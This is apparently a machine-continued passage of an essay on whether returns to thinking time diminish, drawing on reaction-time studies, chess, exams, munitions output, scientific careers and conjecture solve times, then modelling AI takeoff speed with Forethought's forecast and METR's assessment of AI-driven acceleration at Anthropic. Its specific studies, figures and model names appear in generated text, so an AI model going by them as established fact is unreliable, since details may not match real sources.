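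Mathematics and AI research may differ more in how easily agents can recognise success than in how returns diminish. A correct proof settles the question completely, and hours of failed attempts do no harm if a reliable check rejects them all. The speedrun agents had a score after every experiment, but they had to average many runs to trust it, and a real gain of half a percent was a good result. Each further experiment in Epoch's test gave the agents another chance to mistake luck for progress.

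### Data that would settle the question

OpenAI could answer much of the question from its existing records by publishing how much computation the model used on each of the roughly 4,000 problems, when it stopped and whether it succeeded. Anyone could then compare success rates from one hour of work to the next.

If most attempts had a short time limit, OpenAI could run a follow-up experiment, choosing 300 unsolved problems at random and giving each one ten times the original computation. The model would solve about 14 of them if solution times were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, as in the example, and almost none if extra computation no longer helped. At $1,100 per problem, ten times Binder's average, the experiment would cost about $330,000, roughly an eighth of what OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

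A second experiment could separate the effect of longer thinking from that of better models. Researchers would give an older model a hundred times the usual computation on problems that a newer model solved in a few hours. The older model's training data ended before the solutions came out, so without internet access it could not have seen them. If it solved many of the problems, longer thinking could largely make up for a weaker model. If it solved hardly any, the recent progress in mathematics came from better models, and giving older models more time would have achieved little.

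## How people's performance changes with minutes, hours and weeks of thought

Psychologists have studied the link between thinking time and accuracy for more than a century. In experiments, they can control the thinking time and test the same person at several speeds. Most of these experiments last seconds or minutes, because few volunteers will spend a month on one problem. The evidence on hours and weeks comes mainly from exams and a munitions factory, where other things also affect the results.

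### Seconds: a ceiling that more time does not raise

As Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, explains, the leading theory of quick decisions is that the brain samples noisy evidence and answers once the evidence for one option passes a threshold. A higher threshold takes longer to reach, but it lets more of the noise average out. Experimenters can control the time by setting deadlines or by making people wait for a signal before they answer. Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues (2014), in *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, give the usual formula for the resulting curve:

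d′(t) = λ × (1 − e^(−β(t − δ))).

Here d′ measures how well a person tells the options apart, with zero meaning guessing, and t is the time taken to answer. Before time δ, people can only guess. After that, accuracy rises towards a ceiling λ at a rate set by β.

Suppose δ is 0.3 seconds and β is 5 per second. The person reaches 63% of the ceiling after half a second, 97% after one second and 99.98% after two. Doubling β raises the half-second figure to 86% but makes no noticeable difference at two seconds. Someone who thinks faster but has the same ceiling therefore does better only under time pressure.

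Heitz and Engle found this pattern when they compared people with high and low working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. The participants had to name the middle letter of rows such as HHSHH, with deadlines between 200 and 700 milliseconds. Both groups' accuracy started at chance and seemed to reach the same ceiling, but the high-memory group reached it faster on rows with conflicting letters.

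The formula has the same shape as the one *Scaling over Scaling* uses for repeated attempts by language models, and both imply returns that fade faster than logarithmically. But it is only a convenient description. Ivanoff and colleagues quote Wayne Wickelgren, who promoted these curves in the 1970s, as warning that nobody knows their true mathematical form. The curves also describe tasks in which the person sees all the relevant information at once and has nothing to work out in stages.

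### Minutes: chess moves

Chess requires planning, and computers play it well enough to grade human moves. In a 2012 experiment by Moxley and colleagues, players had five minutes per position and thought aloud while they looked for the best move. Vidulich and Tsang (2026) report in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* that the players' final moves were significantly better than the first moves they mentioned, especially in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea in 73% of the easy positions but only 22% of the difficult ones. For the weaker players, the figures were 50% and 25%.

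The experiment probably understates how much the players gained from thinking, because they had already spent some time thinking before they mentioned their first move. According to *Intuition in chess*, players typically spend a couple of minutes getting to know a position before they propose anything.

Two studies of real games compared how grandmasters played at different speeds. Chabris and Hearst (2003) counted blunders, defined as moves at least about one and a half pawns worse than the computer's choice. Vidulich and Tsang added up errors of every size in 104 pairs of games by 20 grandmasters, with the same two opponents in both games of a pair.

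| Study | Time per move | Errors in slow games | Errors in fast games | Increase per halving of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chabris and Hearst | 3 minutes or under 30 seconds | 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves | 6.85 | About 13% |
| Vidulich and Tsang | 3 minutes or 7.5 seconds | 0.20 pawns lost per move | 0.38 | About 15% |

If errors kept falling at these rates, a grandmaster would need 30 to 55 times as long per move to halve them, or one and a half to three hours. But each study compared only two speeds, so neither can show whether the gains continue beyond three minutes.

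Psychologists disagree about whether these effects are large. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, argues that if players relied mainly on calculating ahead, cutting their time sixfold should have increased blunders by far more than 36.5%. He concludes that grandmasters depend mostly on recognising familiar patterns. But small differences in errors decide games at this level. In Vidulich and Tsang's data on slow games, winners lost 0.15 pawns per move and losers lost 0.39, a gap only slightly larger than the one between slow and fast play.

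The effect of having less time to think on Garry Kasparov's play also looks small or large depending on how it is measured. When he played several masters at once, and so had less time for each game, he performed at a rating of 2646 instead of 2750. Gobet and Herbert Simon considered the loss small, but other researchers pointed out that it would have dropped the world's best player to about 60th place.

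*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* found that results in five-minute games accounted for 64% to 81% of the differences in players' rankings at normal speed. This correlation shows only that the same people tend to win at both speeds, although it is often cited as evidence that slow thought matters little. The correlation would be perfect even if everyone played far worse in fast games, as long as the order stayed the same. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (2007) found that differences in skill predict results less well as time gets shorter, so strong players seem to need their thinking time at least as much as weak ones.

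Knowledge still matters much more than a few extra minutes. According to Gobet, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot observed that Max Euwe, a former world chess champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

The time a chess player chooses to spend on a move is a poor guide to how much thinking helps. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) analysed more than 215,000 moves by professionals. In slow games, each additional minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the best move, probably because players think longest about the positions they find hardest. Yet players chose better moves when they had more time left on the clock. Researchers who compare long and short answers from AI models face the same problem.

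### Hours: exams with extra time

An exam lasts hours but consists mostly of short problems, so extra time gives people only a little longer for each one. The largest experiment used the SAT, an American university entrance test. According to Science News' *Extra Time, Math, and the SAT*, researchers divided about 100,000 people who took it in October 2000 into ten groups and gave them extra sections of different lengths. In *Effects of Extra Time on Performance on New SAT Questions*, Bridgeman and Cline (2007) gave thousands of school students 40 minutes for sections designed to take 25.

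In these experiments, about 50% more time raised scores by 10 to 20 points in mathematics and by about 10 points in the verbal part, on a scale from 200 to 800. The mathematics gain corresponds to 17 to 34 points per doubling of time. Some of it probably came from students reaching questions they would otherwise have left blank, rather than from deeper thought.

Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues (2005), in *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance*, also tested double time. They found that extra time helped students of medium and high ability but did little or nothing for the weakest, and that too much could hurt performance. We would expect this if extra time helps only people who already know enough to make progress.

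Studies of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, found similar results. Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline (2003), in *Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores*, found some improvement with more time. In *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, about 300 prospective graduate students each wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. The 60-minute essays scored significantly better on average, and self-described slow writers gained no more from the extra time than the others.

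None of these tests measures how performance changes when someone works on one hard problem all day. RE-Bench comes closer, and human experts' scores on it were still improving between two and eight hours, but its tasks let people run experiments as well as think.

### Breaks: when time away from the problem helps

People sometimes solve a problem after putting it aside, which psychologists call incubation. Sio and Ormerod, in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009), combined 117 studies and found that a break improved performance by about 0.3 standard deviations on average. If scores are normally distributed, a typical person who took a break would do better than about 62% of those who didn't. The effect was roughly twice as large for divergent thinking, where people come up with many different ideas.

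Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem longer before them. An easy task during the break was better than a demanding task or no task, which is hard to explain if the only benefit is rest. The mind might keep working on the problem unconsciously, or people might forget a misleading approach and start again with a better one.

Psychologists have given chess experts positions with a familiar solution and a better but less familiar one, and found that the familiar idea can keep the experts from seeing the better one. Spending more minutes on the wrong idea achieves little, but a break might help even though it adds no deliberate thought.

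Elapsed time and thinking time can therefore have separate effects. Ten hours of work spread over two weeks may achieve more than ten hours in one day, and someone counting only working hours would miss this difference. A simulated human brain running at high speed might still need breaks between sessions, though they would take little calendar time.

### Weeks: output in a munitions factory

The best-known data on long working weeks come from Britain in the First World War, when many munitions workers worked more than 60 hours a week. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, reanalysed 122 weekly observations of four groups in one large factory, about 210 people. Average weekly hours ranged from 24 to 72.5. Most workers were paid by the piece, so the factory kept careful records of their output.

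Output rose in proportion to hours worked up to about 49 hours a week. Beyond that, in Pencavel's fitted curve, the output added by each further hour falls in a straight line, reaching zero at about 63 hours, where total output peaks. The curve gives approximately the following results.

| Hours worked in the week | 40 | 49 | 56 | 63 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, measured in ordinary hours of work | 40 | 49 | 54 | 56 | 54 |

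Lengthening the working week from 49 to 63 hours adds only as much output as seven ordinary hours. Working on Sundays reduced weekly output by about 10% for the same total hours. Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

The decline in this curve must come from the workers, because making shells doesn't use up ideas and the work is the same in the sixtieth hour as in the first. The curve of a thinker running out of ideas looks similar. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), Pencavel also examined how output depends on working time in neighbouring weeks. He argues that after a long week, people don't have enough time to recover before the next one.

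Hours at the factory varied with military demand, illness, holidays and shortages of material, so they weren't random. People who were too sick to work also dropped out of the data, so the true effect of fatigue may have been larger. 49 hours is not a general limit for researchers. Mental work may tire people sooner, or interest in a problem may keep them going longer. A limit for researchers would be difficult to measure, because the result of an hour's thought may not appear until months later.

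### Which of these limits apply to AI

The decline in the munitions factory is little evidence about AI, because computers don't get tired. On Pencavel's curve, a worker's weekly output never exceeds what 56 hours at the ordinary hourly rate would produce. A machine could work at that rate for all 168 hours of the week and produce three times as much.

Boredom shouldn't limit a machine in the same way either, although the agents in METR's speedrun often stopped early for other reasons. The intuition that a century of thought would be barely better than a year comes from people who get tired, lose interest and forget what they thought months ago, so a tireless thinker with a good memory would probably keep making progress for longer than that intuition suggests.

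The equal ceilings in Heitz and Engle's experiment and the weakest students' small gains from extra time are more relevant to AI than the fatigue data. In both cases, the ceiling depends on what the thinker knows and can do, and missing knowledge limits models as well as people.

The chess results apply only partly to machines. Gobet points out that computers can make up for a lack of chess knowledge by searching through huge numbers of positions, which people can't do. A machine may therefore keep improving long after a grandmaster with the same knowledge would level off, at least on problems where search works and the machine can recognise a good result.

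Bad framing also affects language models, which can get stuck repeating one answer when they revise their own work. A pause doesn't help a model, because it isn't running during the pause, but a developer can restart it without its earlier reasoning. This may have much the same effect as a break in which a person forgets a bad idea. Losing earlier reasoning can also do harm, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. One advantage of AI systems is that a developer can keep the full record for one attempt and hide it from another.

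People may have an advantage over today's models on long problems because they learn as they work. A speed–accuracy experiment measures the ceiling on a person's accuracy over a few seconds, when their knowledge hardly changes. Over several months, the same person can learn a new technique and solve problems they couldn't solve before. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it thinks, so it has to keep anything it learns in its context or notes.

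## What scientific careers show about long-run returns

Scientific careers often last 40 years or more, and they are the longest periods of one person's thinking for which much data exists. Because scientists work on many problems in that time, researchers can use their records to study whether someone who keeps changing problems eventually runs out of ideas, but can learn little from them about staying on one problem for decades.

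### Simonton's model and the equal-odds rule

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton built an influential model of creative careers. As Hambrick (1998) explains in a summary of it, each person starts with a fixed number m of workable ideas. At any moment the person has yet to think of some of these, has others in a notebook, and has turned the rest into finished works. New ideas come at a rate a, in proportion to those not yet thought of. The person finishes works at a rate b, in proportion to the ideas in the notebook. After t years, yearly output is

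m × ab/(b − a) × (e^(−at) − e^(−bt)).

Output rises while the notebook fills up and falls once few new ideas remain. If a is 4% a year and b is 5%, output peaks after about 22 years.

| Years of work | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all ideas turned into works, % | 7 | 22 | 53 | 87 | 99.9 |

With these rates, someone who worked forever would produce less than twice as much as in a 40-year career. The same limit would apply to a mind that could think for centuries, but it follows directly from the assumption that m is fixed. This means that people in the model never learn anything that gives them new ideas. A rise and fall in output could also have many other causes.

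Simonton's other main claim is the equal-odds rule, which holds that each work has on average the same chance of becoming a major one, no matter when in a career it comes. Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199* describes his 1985 study of ten distinguished psychologists, which tested whether their success rate rose with expertise, fell as enthusiasm faded, peaked at some age or stayed constant. Citations to their papers fitted a constant rate best.

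The rule also implies that the average quality of a person's papers doesn't depend on how many they write, as *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity* (2022) points out. But the rule holds only roughly. Hambrick reports correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between people's total works and their major works, so some people succeed more often per attempt than others.

If one work in 20 is major, 100 works contain five major ones on average and 200 contain ten. Returns per work are then constant, even over decades, but returns per year can still fall if a person finishes fewer works each year.

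### The most-cited paper can come at any point

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea on 2,887 physicists who had published for at least 20 years. They counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. They found that a physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, and called this the random-impact rule. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, while John Fenn did his Nobel-winning work late in life, after Yale had forced him to retire.

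Physicists usually published their most-cited paper in the first two decades of their careers. This pattern hardly changed when Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers, so the timing depended on when physicists published most. There was no sign that individual papers got better or worse over a career.

Sinatra and colleagues explain the differences between scientists by modeling a paper's citations as Q × p, where p is the luck of the project and Q is a factor specific to each scientist. They estimated Q separately from the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers. For 95% of the scientists, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce.

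These results imply that returns differ greatly depending on whether we count all good papers or only the best one. In the model, the logarithm of p follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of about 0.96. Going from 100 papers to 1,000 increases the number of papers above any given standard tenfold, but it raises the expected best draw by 0.73 standard deviations, which roughly doubles the citations of the best paper. A person whose Q is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, which raises the citations of their best paper about as much as writing four times as many papers would.

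*And, not or* (2017) supports the idea that prolific authors' best papers are better mostly because these authors have more chances to produce a good one. Shuffling citations among each author's papers produced nearly the same relationship between quantity and quality as the real data.

It is surprising that Q doesn't rise, since scientists presumably gain skill over 20 years. Growing skill may make up for a shrinking supply of good ideas, as it seemed to for the two speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) shows that a model in which scientists copy references from each other's papers could also explain the Q finding. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* argues that early success can bring later success, so that luck looks like a stable personal trait.

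The sample also leaves out people whose ideas ran out early. It includes only physicists who published at least once every five years, so anyone who stopped after a decade wasn't counted. *How Many Is Too Many?* gives a hint of this selection in its finding that longer careers contain a higher share of top-cited papers, perhaps because successful researchers are more likely to stay.

*Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a scientist's most successful papers tend to cluster in a streak, which a constant Q doesn't explain. The streak starts at a random point in the career, and the scientist doesn't publish more than usual during it. A streak might begin when someone finds a good line of inquiry and end when that line becomes less promising. If so, returns diminish within a line, but the scientist may find another. Streaks could also come partly from citation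 habits, since readers who discover one paper often cite the author's others.

### Do older scientists have less original ideas?

Citations measure attention, and a late-career paper that adds detail to an old idea can be heavily cited. Some researchers therefore use a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* found that scientists' most disruptive work comes earlier than chance would predict, unlike their most-cited work.

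Cui and colleagues studied 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years and reported in *Science* in 2026 that the chance of writing a highly disruptive paper falls sharply with career age. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) reply that the index measures citing habits. A paper with only three citations can score as disruptive if two of the citing papers don't cite its references. In Cui and colleagues' data, disruptive papers make up the largest share of a country's papers in Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), compared with 26.9% in China.

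In *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 206,130 scientists and looked for disruptive papers that later work didn't displace in turn. The chance of writing one rose from about 1% at the start of a career to 2.2% by the 40th year, except in mathematics and computer science, where it fell. Deng and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs in these fields may depend more on individual insight and less on experience, resources or reputation.

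This exception matters because mathematics is the field closest to pure thinking. It would fit the view that people gradually run out of original ideas, and that experience and resources hide the decline in other fields. But the measure depends on citations, and among equally disruptive papers, those by senior scientists attracted more citations, media attention and grants. Reputation may therefore account for much of the rise in other fields.

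### Output over a career

Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, found that most of the individual careers they examined did not follow the pattern researchers had described for decades, in which scientific output rises quickly to an early peak and then slowly declines. The average curve for 2,453 computer science professors in the United States and Canada had roughly that shape, with a peak after about five years. But when they fitted curves to 1,091 individual careers of 10 to 25 years, only about a fifth followed the pattern. The others included steady growth, steady decline, and a fall followed by a rise.

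In *Universal productivity patterns in research careers*, Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro (2023) found more support for a rise and fall in productivity among 8,493 leading Brazilian researchers in 56 disciplines. They adjusted for the general growth in publishing and grouped careers of similar shape. Curves with a single peak were the most common, at 39%, though the peak usually came around mid-career. They described 27% of careers of 10 to 14 years and 65% of those longer than 24 years. Way and colleagues may have seen few such curves partly because many of the careers they studied were still too short.

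Scientists can publish fewer papers without getting less from each hour of thinking. Way and colleagues note that after tenure, professors work about as many hours as before but spend more of them on service and fewer on research. A professor who halves their research time and writes half as many papers still produces the same number per hour of research. Ageing probably explains less of the decline in papers, at least according to *The combined effects of age and seniority on research performance* (2018), which places the start of significant decline in the relevant mental abilities at around age 80.

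Rising output is just as hard to interpret. Among the highest-impact physicists in Sinatra and colleagues' data, yearly output nearly tripled over a career. But senior scientists usually have students and larger groups, so many of their later papers contain other people's thinking. About 70% of the computer scientists were first author on a smaller share of their papers in years four to six as professors than in their first three years.

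### More years of learning

Before scientists can add to a field, they have to learn what others have found, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. The learning takes longer as a field advances, and *Beginner's Charm* (2025) notes that this leaves scientists less time to add to the field. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones estimated that Nobel laureates and great inventors started producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the 20th century than at its beginning.

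This makes returns across generations look worse than returns to one long-lived thinker would be. Suppose a career lasts 40 years and the first ten are training. Over 1,000 years, 25 people working one after another would spend 750 years at the frontier. If training took 18 years, they would spend only 550. Someone who lived for 1,000 years and trained only once would have about 980, minus the time spent keeping up with new results.

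The advantage is less than twofold in this example, so repeated training explains only a modest part of the research lost to short lives. Jones also found that researchers who start later don't finish later, since greater productivity after early middle age doesn't make up for the lost years. A mind running 50 times faster than a person would complete eight years of study in about two months. Developers can also copy a trained AI, so most AI researchers would never have to repeat the training.

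### What Fields medallists do after the prize

The Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, goes to mathematicians under 40. Borjas and Doran (2013), in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared winners with similarly brilliant contenders who didn't win. Both groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. Afterwards, the winners started to study unfamiliar topics and wrote fewer papers than the contenders.

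The prize probably changed what the winners wanted to do, since their ideas are unlikely to have run out in the year they received a medal. They no longer needed to prove themselves and were free to explore. Moving to a new subject also means taking on part of the burden of knowledge again, so output should drop at first even if the move is a good one.

Someone who counts only papers could easily mistake the medallists' exploration of new fields for diminishing returns to thinking. They could also miss real diminishing returns, because researchers who want a promotion may continue to publish minor results on an old topic long after they would have learned more by leaving it. Counting papers doesn't show whether the medallists' exploration was worthwhile, because one important result in a new field may matter more than ten routine ones in the old field.

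### How long conjectures wait for a proof

Records of open problems avoid some of these difficulties, since a proof is a much clearer success than a well-cited paper. The time it takes to prove a conjecture varies widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists examples that include the Adams conjecture, which took eight years, and the Heawood conjecture, which took 78.

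The average time to solve a problem comes out too low if it is calculated only from solved problems, because it leaves out those still open. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, therefore studied 144 conjectures listed on Wikipedia, 60 settled and 84 still open. The simplest model that fitted gave each conjecture a constant 1% chance of being settled each year, or an average wait of 100 years. Binder's rates for well-known problems between 1975 and 2025 are similar, at 1.0% to 1.3% a year.

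If conjectures are settled at a constant rate, one that has been open for a century is as likely to be settled next year as a new one. Hisano and Sornette used their model to estimate a 41% chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. (The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.) A rate of 1% a year gives 41% over the 53 years from 1971, when the question was first posed. But the problem was still open in 2012, and at that rate the chance of settling it in the remaining 12 years was only 11%.

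A constant rate per year implies constant returns to effort only if the effort per year was also constant. Hisano and Sornette use world population, which grew by about 1.8% a year, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. The rate of new conjectures grew by about 2% a year. If the additional mathematicians spread out over the additional conjectures, each conjecture received about the same effort every year, and returns were constant.

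If the effort on each conjecture instead grew by 2% a year, the same data imply steeply diminishing returns. In the next table, one unit of effort is the work done in a conjecture's first year.

| Years since the conjecture | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort so far | 0 | 11 | 86 | 319 | 2,680 |
| Share solved, % | 0 | 9.5 | 39 | 63 | 86 |
| Chance of a solution per further unit of effort, % | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

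After a century, a unit of effort is about a seventh as likely to succeed as it was at the start. Some of this decline would occur because mathematicians solve the easier conjectures first, leaving the harder ones. Returns on each conjecture could still be constant, just as a benchmark whose problems vary widely in difficulty can produce a logarithmic curve.

Hisano and Sornette caution that growth in the number of mathematicians largely hides the true distribution of waiting times, and that several other distributions fitted about as well. The list also omits many conjectures that were solved within a few years or decades, because a problem usually becomes famous when people try and fail to solve it. The true chance of a solution in the early years is therefore probably higher than 1%, which would make the later decline steeper.

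### Whole fields

Kang and colleagues claim that knowledge grows linearly. If the effort behind it grows exponentially, the returns to that effort are logarithmic. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep economic growth constant.

This means that each decade of progress takes a team of fixed size longer than the last. The first decade takes about 13 years of the team's work, the second 23 and the fifth 112. The team would need about 250 years to make as much progress as the field would make in 50 years at its historical pace. A team that thought 50 times faster and never waited for experiments would need five years rather than one.

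This calculation treats all of the extra effort as necessary. If λ is 0.5, much of that effort made up for the inefficiency of working in parallel. A fast team of fixed size would avoid that inefficiency and need only about two years. Both figures depend on economic growth being a fair measure of research output, which Fort and colleagues' patent data call into question. A fast team might also lack the new instruments and outside discoveries that contributed to those 50 years of progress.

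### From scientists to AI

Scientific careers show little sign that people run out of ideas within a few decades if they are free to change problems. The equal-odds and random-impact rules both point to a roughly constant chance of success per paper. But duties and changing motives reduce late output, while reputation, students and the departure of unsuccessful scientists make late careers look better. Nobody has measured all of these biases together, so the data are compatible with returns per hour of thought falling considerably over 40 years, or even rising.

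Most of these influences wouldn't affect an AI system in the same way. It doesn't get tired or serve on committees, and its developers can keep it on research for as long as they like. But Simonton's fixed supply of ideas may describe a model with fixed weights better than it describes a person. Opus 4.8 kept adjusting settings on the speedrun after its last successful change, much like someone who has run out of ideas. A scientist in that position could get new ideas by learning a new subject.

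A better-controlled study of people would follow everyone who entered a field and record the hours they spent thinking about each problem, including problems they abandoned. Judges would rate the results without knowing the authors' names or ages. A funder could also randomly assign its fellows five or ten years on a problem, with no teaching or administrative duties, to test whether staying with a problem longer produces better results. Few researchers would agree to this, and the study would take a decade.

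Researchers could run a comparable experiment much sooner with AI agents. They would give one group of agents a long series of problems and let them keep their notes. Fresh copies of the same model would then attempt the later problems without the notes, using the same computation per problem. If the experienced agents did better, one long career would be more productive than the same amount of work split among several short ones. If they did worse, their old habits would be hurting them more than their experience helped.

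The experiment would have to be large because major successes are rare. If experience raised the success rate from 5% to 7.5%, researchers would need about 1,500 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No scientist works on that many problems in a lifetime, but OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 for the October release alone.

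## What the evidence implies for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities rise once AI does most AI research. Before that point, a company has to hire people to get more research labour. Afterwards, better AI also means more or faster AI researchers, so each improvement helps to produce the next one. Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research effort.

### The research equation

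Most forecasts start from an equation that economists use for technology in general. Let S be the quality of AI software, which covers everything except the chips, and let R be the research input. Then

growth rate of S = a × R^λ / S^β,

where a is a constant, λ is the parallelisation penalty, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research input combines labour L with compute for experiments C:

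R = L^α × C^(1−α).

Once AI does the research, labour grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. If compute stays fixed, each doubling of software has two effects:

1. Labour doubles, which multiplies the pace of progress by 2^(λα).
2. Ideas get harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^β.

The next doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the last. With p = λα and r = λα/β, this factor is 2^(p(1/r − 1)), so progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

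The table shows three generations of improvement, each of which doubles the quality of software. The first takes 100 days, and p is 1.

| Days needed | First doubling | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 100 | 135 | 181 | 416 |
| r = 1.3 | 100 | 85 | 73 | 258 |

The difference in doubling time is modest at first, but the tenth doubling would take about four years with r at 0.7 and 24 days with r at 1.3. A smaller p makes both the slowdown and the speedup more gradual. With p at 0.3, the third doubling takes 120 days if r is 0.7 and 91 days if r is 1.3.

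When labour grows steadily, r is also the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research labour doubles. If we measure progress in doublings, these returns are logarithmic. So someone can believe that returns to thinking are logarithmic and still expect an explosion, because each doubling of software also doubles the labour available for the next one. In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, each unit of improvement adds only one unit of work.

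### Forethought's forecast

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, applies this equation to 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, the same 900-fold increase in labour that Forethought had asked five AI researchers about. For its forecast, Forethought assumes that software progress would at first become 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

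The estimates in that range vary widely by method. The five researchers' guesses for the speedup in total AI progress have a geometric mean of 5 times, which Forethought converts to 10 times for software alone. When the same people estimated each source of speedup separately, such as fewer bugs or smaller experiments, their answers implied 28 times. Another estimate, of 21 times, is based on researchers' guess that they would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute.

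When 900 times the labour makes progress 8 times as fast, the pace grows with labour to the power of about 0.31, so doubling the labour raises the pace by only 24%. If the same exponent applied afterwards, and r were at Forethought's median of 1.2, each doubling of software would take about 3.5% less time than the one before, and software would have to improve a millionfold for the pace to double. At these central values, the speed of takeoff depends much more on the initial jump than on the acceleration that follows.

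A large initial speedup can matter even if r is below 1. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speedup would cut this to about 11 days. With r at 0.7 and p at 1, progress would return to its old pace after seven doublings, but by then software would have improved 128-fold in less than eight months, compared with 21 months at the old pace.

Forethought also assumes that software will eventually hit a ceiling, 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its level when AI takes over the research. About four of these orders would come from making training as efficient as human learning. Estimates of the rest, such as gains from better data, involve a lot of guesswork. In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2 and the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after a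 46-fold improvement, and progress slows from then on.

Forethought ran the model many times with different values and got these probabilities:

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

These years count progress from software and compute together, but the simulation holds compute fixed, so all of its progress comes from software. Growing compute would make progress faster. The model also leaves out pauses for people to check safety or understand what the AI has done, which would slow progress. Forethought itself has little confidence in the exact numbers.

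### How well anyone knows r

Forethought puts r between 0.4 and 3.6 and treats it as uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale. The 60% odds of acceleration are the share of the range above 1 on that scale, so they depend on the range being accurate.

The historical estimate of r compares how fast software improves with how fast research effort grows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects measurements of software efficiency. From 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given ability halved about every 3.6 months, though part of that drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought uses a halving time of six months for both.

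If research effort doubled every nine months, r would be 9/6, or 1.5. But r would be 1.8 at one end of the confidence interval for training and 0.64 at the other, so these data alone can't show whether it is above or below 1.

The historical ratio also attributes to labour the progress that came from growth in compute. If labour and compute grew equally fast and mattered equally, r with compute held fixed would be half the ratio, or 0.75 instead of 1.5. Forethought adjusts for this. It also adjusts r upward because better software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous, but nobody has measured either adjustment well.

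### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The forecast concerns full automation, but partial automation should already have some effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks for this effect inside a leading company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

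METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

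METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that the team was not unanimous and that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could make the later speedup look larger. However, the unreleased models that METR could include make a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old rate.

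METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It subjectively estimates that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current speedup. If that is right and progress is twice as fast, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. One Anthropic researcher, however, thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers speed up. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as finding no bottleneck or steep decline in returns that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check the underlying analysis.

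Small differences in judgement mattered. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold in July.

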